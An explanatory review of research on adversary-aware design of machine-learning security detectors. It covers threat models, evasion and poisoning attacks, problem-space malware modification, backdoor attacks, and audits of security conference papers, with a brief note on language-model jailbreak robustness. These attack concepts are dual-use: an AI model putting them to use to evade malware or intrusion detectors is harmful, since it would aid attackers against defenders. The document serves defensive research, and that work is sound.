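# Why machine-learning security detectors are rarely designed with an adversary in mind: how research treats robustness, adaptability and explainability

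## What is a machine-learning security detector, and what makes its design adversary-aware?

A machine-learning security detector is a program that labels inputs as malicious or benign using a rule learned from labelled examples. The inputs can be executable files, Android apps, emails, web pages or records of network traffic. Organisations use these detectors because they receive far more inputs each day than analysts could check, and because a rule learned from thousands of past attacks may catch a new attack that doesn't match the stored signature of any known attack.

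Machine-learning security detectors use much the same techniques as programs that recognise faces or sort photographs, but some of their inputs come from people who want them to fail. Malware writers, for example, have every reason to rewrite malware that a detector blocks. Researchers have studied this problem since 2004, in a field now called adversarial machine learning. Even so, many papers that propose a detector are performance-only studies, which judge it only by its scores on fixed test data that nobody has altered to evade it. In adversary-aware design, researchers start by specifying an adversary who knows about the detector and tries to defeat it, and they test the detector against that adversary.

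### One file's path through a detector

Programmers download much of their code from public repositories, and attackers upload packages there that steal passwords from whoever installs them. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) presents a fairly ordinary detector for one such repository, the Python Package Index (PyPI).

When someone uploads a new package to PyPI, the detector collects it from the feed of releases. A feature extractor reduces the package, whatever its size, to about 380 numbers. They measure how many lines and words it has, how many files of each type, how often its code calls any of 215 functions that matter for security (such as those that open a network connection or run a system command), and how random its text strings look. A model turns these numbers into a score. Here the model is XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees,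 and the team trained it on packages from a collection of 3,190 malicious and 3,368 benign ones. If the score is above a threshold, the detector raises an alert and a person reads the code. Otherwise, the package goes through and probably nobody looks at it.

The operator chooses the threshold, since training does not determine where it should lie. A lower threshold catches more malicious packages but also causes more false alarms.

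The word "detector" covers the feature extractor, the model and the threshold, because an attacker can exploit any of them. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that imprecise parsing during feature extraction can let an attacker hide malicious content from the model. Attackers can also exploit the surrounding software. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) attacked deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users, with full access to their internals. They often found the weakness in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, where making each model more accurate would not have fixed it.

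### What the usual scores measure

A detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. It can flag a malicious file (a true positive, TP) or miss it (a false negative, FN), and it can pass a benign file (a true negative, TN) or flag it (a false positive, FP). Researchers compute the common scores from counts of these outcomes:

- True positive rate, also called recall: TP / (TP + FN), the share of malicious files that the detector flags.
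- False positive rate (FPR): FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign files that it flags.
- Precision: TP / (TP + FP), the share of alerts that are correct.
- Accuracy: (TP + TN) / all files, the share of all decisions that are correct.

Take a detector that screens 1,000,000 files a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its true positive rate is 99% and its FPR is 1%, which sounds excellent. One day's work then looks like this:

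| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Benign | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Accuracy is 99%, but only 990 of the 10,980 alerts are real attacks, a precision of about 9%. A program that never flagged anything would reach 99.9% accuracy on the same files without detecting a single attack. For half of the alerts to be correct at the same true positive rate, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.1%.

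Arp and colleagues list the neglect of this arithmetic, the base-rate fallacy, among ten common pitfalls in security research. Over 80 days, Montaruli and colleagues ran their detector on 122,398 PyPI releases, 354 of them malicious. With the threshold set for a 1% FPR, accuracy was 98.9% but precision was only about 17%. Recall was 68%, against 95% on the benchmark collection, so the benchmark results overstated the detector's performance even before anyone tried to evade it. PyPI began a malware-scanning pilot in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of the number of false positives. A defence that catches more disguised malware by flagging a few more benign files in every hundred may well be unusable, which tightly limits what a designer can do about adversaries.

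### Threat models

All four scores measure how well a detector did on files as collected. How well it would do against people trying to evade it depends on their goal, knowledge and capabilities, which a threat model describes. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade and more, breaks down each of the three.

An adversary may want a malicious file to pass while everything else works as normal, which is an integrity violation. She may instead want to make the detector unusable for its legitimate users, for example by making it flag so many harmless files that they switch it off, which is an availability violation. She may also want to extract confidential information about the model or its users. Her knowledge can include the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. In a white-box attack she knows all four, in a black-box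 attack she has little beyond the detector's answers, and gray-box attacks lie in between. Biggio and Roli caution that even a black-box attacker knows what the detector is for and has to know roughly what kind of features it uses. For example, adding code that never runs does not help her against a detector that judges programs by their behaviour when they run.

Capability covers which data the adversary can touch and which changes she can make. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also counts query access as a capability, meaning that the attacker can submit inputs and read the results. In a usable threat model for the PyPI detector, the adversary might want a password-stealing package to pass. She does not know the detector's model but can submit packages and read their scores. She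 can rewrite her own code as long as it still steals passwords, but she cannot alter the training data. These assumptions define which attacks are in scope, and a reader can dispute any of them.

Researchers disagree about how strong an adversary to assume. Arp and colleagues, who judged the threat model at least partly inadequate in more than half of the 30 papers they reviewed, recommend white-box attacks where possible. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. Evtimov and colleagues concluded from their experience with deployed systems that cruder attacks than those in the literature were more probable and just as hard to stop. They want designers to consider the attacker's work factor, which is the effort a successful attack takes relative to its reward. Their experience was largely with image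 recognition, so some details may not carry over to malware. The two recommendations are compatible. A white-box test bounds how badly a detector can fail, and an estimate of the work factor helps designers decide which weaknesses are worth spending money to fix. The problem is with papers that do neither, or that do one and claim to have done the other.

The two kinds of attack that matter most for detectors are evasion and poisoning. In evasion, the adversary changes a malicious input so that an already trained detector labels it benign. In poisoning, she corrupts the data from which the detector learns. Every malware author can attempt evasion, since it requires control only over one's own files. Poisoning requires some way into the training data, which is plausible because developers of detectors often collect their examples from open sources to which attackers contribute. Montaruli's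 doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Challenges and Defenses in ML-driven Cybersecurity Systems* (2025), mentions crowd-sourced antivirus labels as one thing that attackers can manipulate. A backdoor attack combines poisoning and evasion, because the adversary plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to the files that she wants the detector to pass.

### Feature space and problem space

The PyPI package existed in two forms: code that a computer can run, which belongs to the problem space, and a list of about 380 numbers, which belongs to the feature space. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formalize this distinction in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. In a slightly simplified version of their notation, z is a real object, φ is the feature extractor and x = φ(z) is the list of numbers. If s is the model's score and t is the threshold,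 the detector flags z when s(φ(z)) ≥ t.

In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change δ to the numbers such that s(x + δ) < t, subject to some limits on δ. In a problem-space attack, the attacker looks for a transformation T of the object itself such that s(φ(T(z))) < t, where T(z) must be a real object that still does its job. For images the two are nearly the same, because the features are often the pixels, which the attacker can set directly. For software they differ, because many programs can share one list of numbers and some lists correspond to no program, so an attacker can't run φ backwards from a desired x + δ to a working file. φ is usually not differentiable either, as *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) also notes in its survey of attacks on executable files, so attackers can't use the standard method from image research, which uses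 calculus to find the direction in which to change each pixel.

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints on problem-space attacks. The first is the set of available transformations, since an attacker may be able to add things to a program but not remove them. The second is preserved semantics, which means the changed object must behave like the original in the respects that matter. They propose checking this with automated tests. The third is plausibility, because an object that looks bizarre to a human inspector may fail even if it fools the model. The fourth is robustness to preprocessing, since a defender might strip out unused code before computing the features. They also describe side-effect features. When an attacker changes an object to alter one feature, other features tend to change too, sometimes in a direction that works against the attack.

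Testing only in the feature space can therefore mislead in either direction. It may overstate the danger by counting attacks that no real file could carry out. It may also understate the danger, because researchers running such tests usually cap the size of δ, but a malware author has no particular reason to keep her changes small as long as the program runs and looks ordinary.

### Reacting to attacks and anticipating them

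Spam filtering shows what happens when designers respond to attacks only after they occur. Early filters looked at the words in a message, so spammers misspelled suspicious words and added innocent ones. In 2005 they began putting the text in attached images, which word-based filters could not read. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that reads text from images. Spammers then added visual noise to defeat that software, and defenders turned to classifiers trained on low-level image properties. Biggio and Roli, who recount this history, call it a reactive arms race, in which designers study an attack and patch the defence only after attackers have studied and broken it. The first victims of each new attack are therefore unprotected.

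They advocate a proactive cycle instead. The designer models the attacker, simulates the likely attacks, designs defences against those that warrant one, and repeats the process before deployment. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a case study on Android malware, uses the term "adversary-aware" for this kind of approach. The designer need not defend against every simulated attack, and may leave the detector as it is if an attack turns out not to be worth the attacker's while. The cycle protects only against attacks that somebody thought to simulate, which is why the repetition matters. Evtimov and colleagues observe that even a robustness benchmark amounts to a static threat model, because the attacker's abilities never change, and that attackers who knew how a defence worked have repeatedly beaten defences that scored well on such benchmarks.

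In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past simple filters and leave the message readable. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first poisoning attacks targeted the automatic generation of signatures for computer worms in 2006 and spam filters in 2008. A workshop on learning in adversarial environments took place in 2007. Attacks on machine learning drew wide attention only from 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues found that barely visible changes to an image could fool deep neural networks. Biggio and Roli object that in much of the later work, researchers took this finding for the start of the field and rediscovered what security researchers already knew.

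### Robustness, adaptability and explainability

Robustness is how well detection holds up when an adversary modifies inputs within a stated threat model. A claim of robustness must therefore specify who the adversary is and what they do. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files and reported that their most aggressive strategy succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious examples. They attributed this to the model's complicated non-linear decision rule. Biggio and Roli recount that later attacks designed for non-linear models evaded detectors of the same type, and they conclude that the original attack had suited only simpler ones. Adaptive attacks are built with knowledge of the specific defence, and a robustness figure obtained without them is weak evidence of how a detector would perform against a determined opponent.

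Adaptability has two senses, which Montaruli treats as separate challenges. One concerns users. During a 37-day trial on PyPI that included 216 malicious releases, Montaruli and colleagues tried the same detector at different thresholds. Set for an FPR of 0.1%, it caught 92 of the 216 and raised 81 false alarms, or about two a day, which volunteers with some 20 minutes a week to spare could manage. At 10% it caught 196, with 9,152 false alarms. That would bury the volunteers. But a software company that watched only the 1,596 releases relevant to its own products got 46 false alarms in the whole period at that setting, and could reasonably prefer it. (No attack hit those products during the trial, so the company's own detection rate remains unknown.)

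In its other sense, adaptability is how well a detector's operators can keep it useful over time. The relation between inputs and labels changes as attackers invent new methods and as ordinary software changes, which researchers call concept drift, so a detector trained on last year's files goes out of date. The terms overlap, and Montaruli himself writes of "robustness to concept drift". Robustness and adaptability are still worth separating, because a test on newer files captures changes that have already happened, whoever made them and for whatever reason, while a robustness test examines what an adversary could do to this detector now.

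Explainability is how far people can learn why a detector reached a decision. Arp and colleagues trained Android malware classifiers on benign apps from Google Play and malicious apps from Chinese app stores. The web address play.google.com was among the five features that pointed most strongly to a benign app, which showed that the classifier had learned to tell where an app came from. When they took the malware from Google Play as well, the recall of Drebin, a well-known detector, fell from 96% to 85%, while its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98%. The explanation exposed a flaw that was hard to see from accuracy alone, so people could then choose better data or features. Explainability differs in kind from robustness and adaptability because it informs people but does not itself stop attacks. A detector that gives a clear reason for every decision may be just as easy to evade as one that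 gives none. Explanations also need testing. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) cites criteria proposed by Warnecke and colleagues, including descriptive accuracy (whether the features that an explanation names really drive the decision) and stability, and warns against judging an explanation by how plausible it looks.

### Performance-only, partly and fully adversary-aware studies

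Studies differ in how far they take the adversary into account. A study is performance-only if it reports scores on unmodified data and nobody in it reacts to the detector. Researchers may split their data by date, tune the threshold to different users and attach an explanation to each alert, but the study is still performance-only if no adversary tries to get past the detector.

The broad middle category includes papers that describe an adversary but never simulate one, papers that attack the feature values without checking that a real file could have the altered values, and papers that use only attacks designed against another model. Each gives the reader some information about an adversary but leaves out something a real one might use.

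A fully adversary-aware study begins with a threat model that covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. The researchers then attack the detector with real objects, including in an adaptive attack, and either use the results in the design or explain why they need not. They also report how much any defence worsens results on unmodified inputs, especially by adding false positives. The PyPI study comes close to this standard for evasion, but it did not test poisoning. Its simulated attacker reads the detector's scores and rewrites source code that must keep working. After strengthening the detector, the team attacked it with new attacks and measured the side effects on live packages. No study covers every adversary, so a study can be fully adversary-aware only with respect to a stated threat model.

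A study that measures only performance is not always defective. When Arp and colleagues graded papers for inappropriate threat models, they had a separate category for papers to which the question does not apply. For example, a tool that searches a company's own source code for accidental mistakes may face no one with a reason to fool it.

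## How often do papers at leading security conferences account for an adversary?

The most direct count comes from Arp and colleagues' audit, for which they drew up their ten pitfalls. They found that in 20 of 30 papers from leading security conferences, the researchers had failed, at least in part, to consider attacks on the machine learning itself. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) audited 88 papers from the same conferences, but they selected only papers about attacking or defending machine learning. Their percentages therefore show what kind of adversary researchers assume, but not how often researchers assume none.

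Both teams used the four conferences they regard as the top venues in computer security: the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, the USENIX Security Symposium, and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium.

### Thirty papers that apply machine learning to security

Arp and colleagues skimmed ten years of proceedings and picked 30 papers that use machine learning prominently, for instance by mentioning it in the abstract or introduction. They chose the papers as representative examples from a range of topics, not at random. Fourteen of the papers are about detecting attacks: six concern malware, four network intrusions, three abuse on social networks and one online scams. The other 16 cover tasks such as finding vulnerabilities in source code, identifying a program's author, and website fingerprinting, in which an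 eavesdropper infers from encrypted traffic which site somebody is visiting.

Two reviewers from a pool of six read each paper independently and then discussed it in front of a third, who could settle disputes. They graded each pitfall as present, partly present, not present or unclear from the text, and noted whether the paper's authors had acknowledged it. When in doubt, they chose the milder grade. Before these discussions, the reviewers' agreement was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and anything above 0.8 counts as reliable. They changed their criteria twice, and each time regraded the papers they had finished.

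The counts below come from their chart of results. The third column gives the number of papers in which a pitfall affected the whole study and the authors never mentioned it. The last column also includes papers in which the pitfall was only partly present or the authors acknowledged it.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Fully present, not acknowledged | Present at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent what the system would meet in use | 18 | 27 |
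| Label inaccuracy | Some labels are wrong or change over time | 3 | 12 |
| Data snooping | Training draws on information that would not be available in practice | 17 | 22 |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns a shortcut unrelated to the security problem | 6 | 7 |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings on the test data | 3 | 5 |
| Inappropriate baseline | Comparisons with other methods are missing or too few | 6 | 8 |
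| Inappropriate performance measures | The scores hide something that matters in use, such as false alarms | 10 | 16 |
| Base-rate fallacy | Researchers forget how rare attacks are when they interpret scores | 3 | 12 |
| Lab-only evaluation | There is no realistic test and no discussion of practical limits | 14 | 19 |
| Inappropriate threat model | Researchers do not consider attacks on the machine learning | 5 | 20 |

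Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers, and at most about a quarter of the 27 to which the question applied dealt with the adversary adequately. The reviewers found the threat-model pitfall fully present in 16 papers, partly present in four and absent in seven. Even those seven may not all have tested their systems against an adversary, because the reviewers also graded a pitfall as absent when authors had narrowed their claims to allow for it. The "17% present" printed beside the pitfall's definition understates how common it was, because that figure covers only five papers and excludes the 11 in which the pitfall was fully present but the authors acknowledged it.

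The authors' candour is interesting here. They acknowledged the weak threat model in 14 of the 20 affected papers. For the other nine pitfalls put together, authors acknowledged the problem in only 19 of 128 cases. Arp and colleagues take their results overall as a sign that researchers are unaware of the pitfalls. That is plausible for data snooping, which none of the 22 affected papers discussed. It fits the threat model much less well, since most of the researchers who neglected the adversary knew that they had and wrote so. (The chart does not distinguish a careful discussion from a single sentence near the end of a paper.)

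Four of the other pitfalls concern how realistic the evaluation is: sampling bias (27 papers), lab-only evaluation (19), unsuitable measures (16) and the base-rate fallacy (12). They also matter for robustness. If a test set is unrepresentative or the scores don't reflect false alarms, the detector's performance before an attack is unknown, so a measured drop under attack is hard to interpret. Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls.

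These numbers come from a small sample of 30 papers that Arp and colleagues picked by hand. Even in a random sample, 20 out of 30 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 49% to 81%. Arp and colleagues concede that their selection is not free from bias, but argue that the papers are often highly cited and typical of this kind of research. The figure is probably best taken as evidence that neglecting the adversary was common at the most selective conferences. It is too rough to compare detection tasks with one another.

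Arp and colleagues also surveyed the people who wrote the 30 papers. Of the 135 contacted, 49 replied, representing 13 of the papers. All of them accepted that their paper might suffer from at least one pitfall. They admitted to 2.77 on average, while the reviewers had found almost five per paper across the whole sample. Lab-only evaluation occurs often in security papers according to 92% of respondents, and the base-rate fallacy according to 77%. The threat-model pitfall was not among the four that respondents most often called frequent, nor among the three that Arp and colleagues single out as easy to avoid.

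### How much the pitfalls distort results

Arp and colleagues then ran four experiments on published systems to measure how much some of the pitfalls inflate results. In one of them, the Android experiment, Drebin had learned to tell app stores apart. A second detector, Opseqs, did worse than Drebin once the malware came from the same store as the benign apps. Its recall fell from 88% to 73% and its precision from 82% to 71%, although its accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%.

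An app drawn at random from AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps, comes from Google Play about 80% of the time, but about 70% of the apps that at least ten antivirus scanners flag come from Chinese markets. Researchers who sample benign and malicious apps from the collection without checking their origin will therefore also largely separate them by store.

The network experiment concerned Kitsune, an intrusion detector that computes 115 features for every packet of traffic. It feeds them to 12 autoencoders, which are neural networks trained to reproduce normal traffic and which make larger errors on traffic unlike it. A final autoencoder combines the results. The test data were 119 minutes of traffic from a network of three PCs and nine smart devices, during which the Mirai malware infected the network. Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune with a rule that uses a single number,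 the frequency of packets in a sliding window of ten seconds. They took the lower and upper quartiles of this number in clean traffic, Q1 and Q3, and flagged any window outside the range

Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) to Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1).

This is the standard rule for spotting outliers. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.6% of the malicious packets, compared with 88.2% for Kitsune.

Arp and colleagues add that the simple rule would not necessarily catch Mirai on a real network, and that Kitsune may well detect other attacks. They argue that the infection in this dataset is far too conspicuous, since packet frequency alone is enough to detect it and the benign traffic seems to stop when the attack begins. Real attack traffic would probably be a tiny share of the total. A high score on such data is therefore little evidence that a detector would catch ordinary intrusions, and even less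 that it would catch an intruder who is trying to avoid detection.

VulDeePecker, the subject of the third experiment, is a neural network that detects vulnerabilities in source code. About a quarter of the 39,757 snippets in its dataset were vulnerable, and some buffer sizes occurred almost only in the safe ones: 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32 were in snippets without a vulnerability. An explanation method showed that the network relied on brackets, commas and the placeholders that stood for numbers such as buffer sizes. A linear model that only counted short runs of tokens, with 18 times fewer parameters, found 96.3% of the vulnerabilities at a false-positive rate of 2.9%, while VulDeePecker found 81.8%. VulDeePecker's preprocessing also cut every snippet to 50 tokens and replaced the numbers with placeholders, so the input sometimes lacked the information needed to decide whether the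 code was vulnerable.

The last experiment tested two programs that identify who wrote a piece of code, using 1,632 files from a programming competition. Contestants work fast and paste in personal templates, much of which they never use. When Arp and colleagues removed unused code from the test files, the accuracy of both programs fell by 48%. After retraining on cleaned files, the losses were only 6% and 7%, which suggests that both programs can learn something real about coding style when they can't rely on unused template code.

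None of the four experiments tested the threat-model pitfall, and none included an attack on Drebin, Opseqs or Kitsune. The audit therefore measures how often researchers neglect the adversary, but not how much this neglect inflates their results. The experiments suggest that it might inflate them because a detector can rely on features, such as an app's store of origin or the volume of traffic, that an attacker can often change without giving up the attack.

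### Eighty-eight papers that already have an adversary

Apruzzese and colleagues started with all 1,549 papers that the four conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. They picked 131 candidates based on session titles, paper titles and abstracts, then discarded 43 after closer reading, including papers on federated learning (in which many parties train a model together) and general discussions that proposed no attack or defence. Two team members independently read each of the remaining 88 papers and answered 12 questions about it. Eight questions covered the study in general, such as what kind of model it attacked and whether it considered cost, and four covered the attacker's knowledge and powers. Their paper also contains three case studies from industry, which are separate evidence about how real attackers behave.

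| What the team coded | Share of the 88 papers |
|---|---|
| Focuses on an attack | 72% |
| Evasion is the main attack | 52% |
| Considers only deep learning (neural networks) | 89% |
| Evaluates on images | 63% |
| Builds only a model, without the system around it | nearly 80% |
| Includes a real, deployed system | 20% |
| Measures the cost of an attack or defence | 57% |
| Does not mention cost | 27% |

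(For the single-model figure, the paper's summary of findings has 20%. The detailed results and the argument built on them make clear that nearly 80% is meant.)

Apruzzese and colleagues consider each of these papers sound, but worry about what the papers leave out as a group. Security detectors are largely missing. According to the summary, only 5% of the papers evaluate on malware, phishing or intrusion data. The paper-by-paper list gives a higher figure, with 12 papers, or 14%, using malware, phishing or network data, though not all of the network papers are about intrusions. Most of the rest concern images, where feature space and problem space are nearly the same. Only ten papers tested any model other than a neural network, but some detectors, such as the PyPI detector, use decision trees. Decision trees have no gradients, so attacks and defences that depend on gradients may not work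 on them.

The figure of nearly 80% matters because a detector includes more than its model, and a test of the model alone can miss attacks on the other parts. In one of the 88 papers, Xiao and colleagues attacked image recognition through the step that shrinks a picture before the model sees it. The shrunken picture had different content from the original, so the system was wrong even though the model correctly labelled what it received. Pierazzi and colleagues' study of problem-space attacks was also among the minority that built more than a bare model.

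About one paper in five included a real system, or at least a model popular enough to have realistic uses. None of these was an "invisible system", Apruzzese and colleagues' term for one that gives the people it monitors no direct or prompt sign of its decisions. A company's network monitor is one example, because an intruder whose connection drops may not learn whether a detector, a rule or an administrator was responsible. Many attackers face such systems, but researchers have studied this situation least because they can rarely get permission to experiment on them.

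The papers made some progress in measuring the practical burden of attacks and defences. Fewer than 30% measured it in 2019, and more than 60% did in the following two years. They usually counted the queries an attacker needs or, for a defence, measured the loss of performance on ordinary inputs. A few papers estimated the attack's cost in money, and two found that stealing a model through a commercial service would cost a few dollars in fees. Apruzzese and colleagues object that most such measurements overlook the time and expertise of the people who develop the attack, so an attack that took specialists weeks to devise can look easy because it needs few queries.

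### What the attacker is supposed to know

Apruzzese and colleagues decline to say what share of the 88 papers assume an attacker with complete knowledge. They recorded what the weakest attacker in each paper knew about the model's parameters, the type of input, the model's output and the training data. They concluded that the combinations differed too much between papers for any trend to mean much.

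Papers also use the labels white-box, gray-box and black-box inconsistently. Shan and colleagues describe a white-box attacker who knows the model's structure and parameters but not its training data. Hui and colleagues call an attacker with nearly the same knowledge gray-box. Black-box attackers have no data or models of their own in some papers, and ready-made models for the same task in others. Two robustness figures with the same label may therefore come from tests against different kinds of attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues propose dropping the labels and having researchers state what the attacker knows about each component of the system.

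Apruzzese and colleagues report that most of the 24 defence papers assume by default that the attacker has perfect knowledge. They would like to see more defences aimed at weaker and more likely attackers. An anonymous reviewer of their paper, in an exchange printed in an appendix, accepted that attackers with perfect knowledge are rare. But the reviewer wanted to separate a defence that holds up when the attacker can only submit queries from one that works only because the attacker does not know what the defender is doing. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed that the concern was legitimate, and replied that referees should not reject a paper merely because it assumes a weaker attacker, if that attacker is a likely one. The reviewer's distinction seems right, and it is compatible with both views, because researchers can restrict an attacker to queries and still let her know which defence she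 faces.

The two audits overlap at one point. Of the 88 papers they reviewed, Apruzzese and colleagues mark six that mainly contribute a machine-learning solution to some problem but also test it against evasion. These deal with malware, phishing, network traffic and software installation. One of them presents FlowLens, a system for classifying network traffic. Its designers began with attackers who did not know it existed, then gave them more knowledge and power. Six papers in three years looks like very few, though the rate is unknown because nobody counted how many papers at the same conferences proposed such systems without testing them against evasion.

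### Evidence from after 2022

Both audits cover research from before 2023. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) is a more recent version of the pitfalls paper, but its percentages come from the same 30 papers.

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) audited 72 papers that relied on large language models or studied their security. The papers appeared in 2023 and 2024 at the four security conferences and at four software engineering conferences. Fifteen researchers, with two assigned to each paper, looked for nine pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the problems found. The figure in the older audit was 22%, but the two lists of pitfalls differ too much for the gap to show a decline.

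Some of the old problems also affect language models. VulDeePecker cut its input to 50 tokens, and language models have input limits too. Evertz and colleagues found that 49% of vulnerable functions exceed a common limit of 512 tokens, so the flaw may be missing from the model's input. When they let 20% of the test data leak into a model's training, its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1) rose by about 0.08 to 0.11. They also found that how well a model resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round its safety training, depended on its exact version and the numerical precision of its stored weights. A robustness result for "GPT-4" or "Llama" without those details may be impossible to reproduce.

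None of this updates the figure of 20 in 30, because a missing threat model is not among the nine pitfalls. The closest is the risk that attackers have poisoned training data scraped from the internet, which was not one of the five pitfalls found in more than a fifth of the papers. The sample also differs. Roughly half of the 72 papers study the safety and security of language models themselves, so many of them are about attacks, and most of the others find or repair flaws in code or generate code. Evertz and colleagues have no category for malware, phishing or intrusion detection.

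The three audits are also less independent than they look, because the same circle of researchers has largely decided what counts as a pitfall. Pierazzi worked on the first two, Apruzzese and colleagues modelled their method partly on that of Arp and colleagues, and Arp and Quiring both worked on *Chasing Shadows*.

Between 2019 and 2021, papers on attacks and defences increasingly measured cost and relied less on images, but the share that tested only a model on its own barely changed. For papers that propose detectors, the count by Arp and colleagues covers the decade before their audit. The work on language models cannot show whether researchers have since become more likely to test a detector against someone trying to evade it.

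## Do reviews of individual detection tasks find the same gap?

Reviews of single detection tasks mostly agree with the cross-task audits, but their figures are hard to compare with the 20 papers in 30. Reviewers in the two largest did not separately count studies in which someone tried to evade the detector. Two others included only papers about adversarial attacks, so neglect of the adversary could hardly appear in their results. The reviews are more useful for their detail on particular tasks, such as how few network intrusion researchers report false alarms.

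### How a review's rules shape what it finds

A systematic review starts with a question and a fixed set of search terms. The reviewers search several databases, drop the papers that fail written inclusion rules, and code the rest, which means recording the same facts about every paper so that they can count them. Often two people screen or code each paper and compare their answers. Many teams follow PRISMA, a guideline from medical research for documenting these stages. Written rules let other people check or repeat the review, but they also limit what it can find. If reviewers search for "adversarial", they will get few papers that ignore the adversary, and the field will look more careful than it is. If they mark a paper down for any one of several shortcomings, nearly every paper will fail. They can code only what a paper reports, so an experiment that researchers ran but did not report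 counts as missing.

Vitorino and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a label that several reviews in this field share), searched four publishers' databases for work since 2017 on adversarial attacks against network intrusion detection. They retrieved 936 records and excluded 703, about 75%, because the papers applied existing attack and defence methods to other datasets or settings. After adding 16 papers from reference lists, they had 98. The exclusion rule makes sense for a survey of methods, but it could also remove papers that propose a detector and test it with a well-known attack. One would have to count those papers to learn how common such tests are.

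Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, kept 53 papers that attack models trained on tabular data, such as loan records or summaries of network connections. They excluded work that focused on defences or measured robustness with established attacks. Rieder, Raschke and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed detectors of web trackers and included only studies that explained how and when their data were collected. One of their aims was to judge how completely such studies report their evaluations, but this requirement had presumably already excluded some of the studies with the worst reporting.

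Other teams started from detectors rather than from attacks on them. *The Missing Link in Network Intrusion Detection* (Dietz, Mühlhauser and colleagues, 2024) collected papers that propose or study machine-learning detectors for company networks. *A Tri-Axis Systematic Literature Review of AI-Powered Cyber Defense* (Chizari, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covered cyber defence broadly but included only studies with an identifiable attack, learning method and dataset. For malware, *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed proposed attacks and defences, so its results describe what these attacks and defences can do rather than how often researchers consider them.

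| Review | Task | Papers and period | What the team recorded | Main results that bear on robustness, adaptability or explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietz and colleagues | Network intrusion | 166, 2018–2023 | 17 possible reasons why companies do not adopt a detector | 61% describe no limitations; 64% may not generalise; 78% leave the detector's decisions unclear |
| Vitorino and colleagues | Network intrusion | 98, from 2017 | How attacks alter data, attack methods, defences | Some attack examples in the literature could not work on a real network |
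| He and colleagues | Malware | Attack and defence proposals up to 2025 | The stage of a detector's life at which each attack or defence first acts | Adaptive attacks have broken features on which many defences rely |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Tabular data | 53, up to 2025 | Eight practical considerations, including whether an attack takes defences into account | Every paper has an adversary, because the rules require one |
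| Rieder and colleagues | Web trackers | 59 and 16 supplementary, 1990–2025 | 29 dimensions of how researchers design and test detectors | Simple and complex detectors alike score in the 80s or 90s |
| Chizari and colleagues | Cyber defence in general | 99, 2019–2025 | Attacks, learning methods, datasets | Researchers rely on a few public datasets and seldom test on several |

### Network intrusion

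Dietz and colleagues wanted to know why companies rarely adopt the intrusion detectors that researchers propose. They interviewed contacts for a monitoring-tool vendor's corporate customers in Germany and invented six typical users, including a compliance officer and a network specialist. From these users' needs they derived 17 hypotheses, such as "data too old" or "no discussion of limitations", and judged whether each one held for each of the 166 papers. One researcher coded each paper, and a second then coded it while able to see the first review. This probably made the coding more consistent, but it meant the second reader was not an independent check, unlike the paired reviewers in Arp and colleagues' audit.

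In 57% of the papers, the researchers reported no false positive rate. In another 30%, the rate was above 1%, which Dietz and colleagues consider too high for practical use. In 60% of the papers, the researchers did not discuss what false alarms would mean for the people using the detector.

Dietz and colleagues addressed adaptability only indirectly. They judged that 64% of the detectors might not generalise, for instance because the researchers used a single dataset or simulated traffic. A third of the papers used no data from 2016 or later, and another 15% did not say when the data was recorded. These figures make it doubtful that the detectors would work on a current network, but do not show how many researchers tested for concept drift.

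As for explainability, three quarters of the papers used black-box models. In 63% of the papers, the researchers offered no sound explanation of the decisions, such as a plot of a decision tree or a ranking of the features by importance, and in 45% they did not list all the features.

Dietz and colleagues did not count evasion separately. They mention it under their last hypothesis as an example of a weakness that authors ought to disclose, and found that 61% of the papers described no limitations. Some of those authors may still have tested against an adversary, so 61% is not the share who ignored evasion. In Arp and colleagues' sample, by contrast, most of the authors who neglected the adversary admitted it. Publication venue may explain some of the difference. Almost half of Dietz and colleagues' 166 papers come from one communications conference and one network-management journal, and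 only about 5% come from the USENIX Security Symposium and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium combined.

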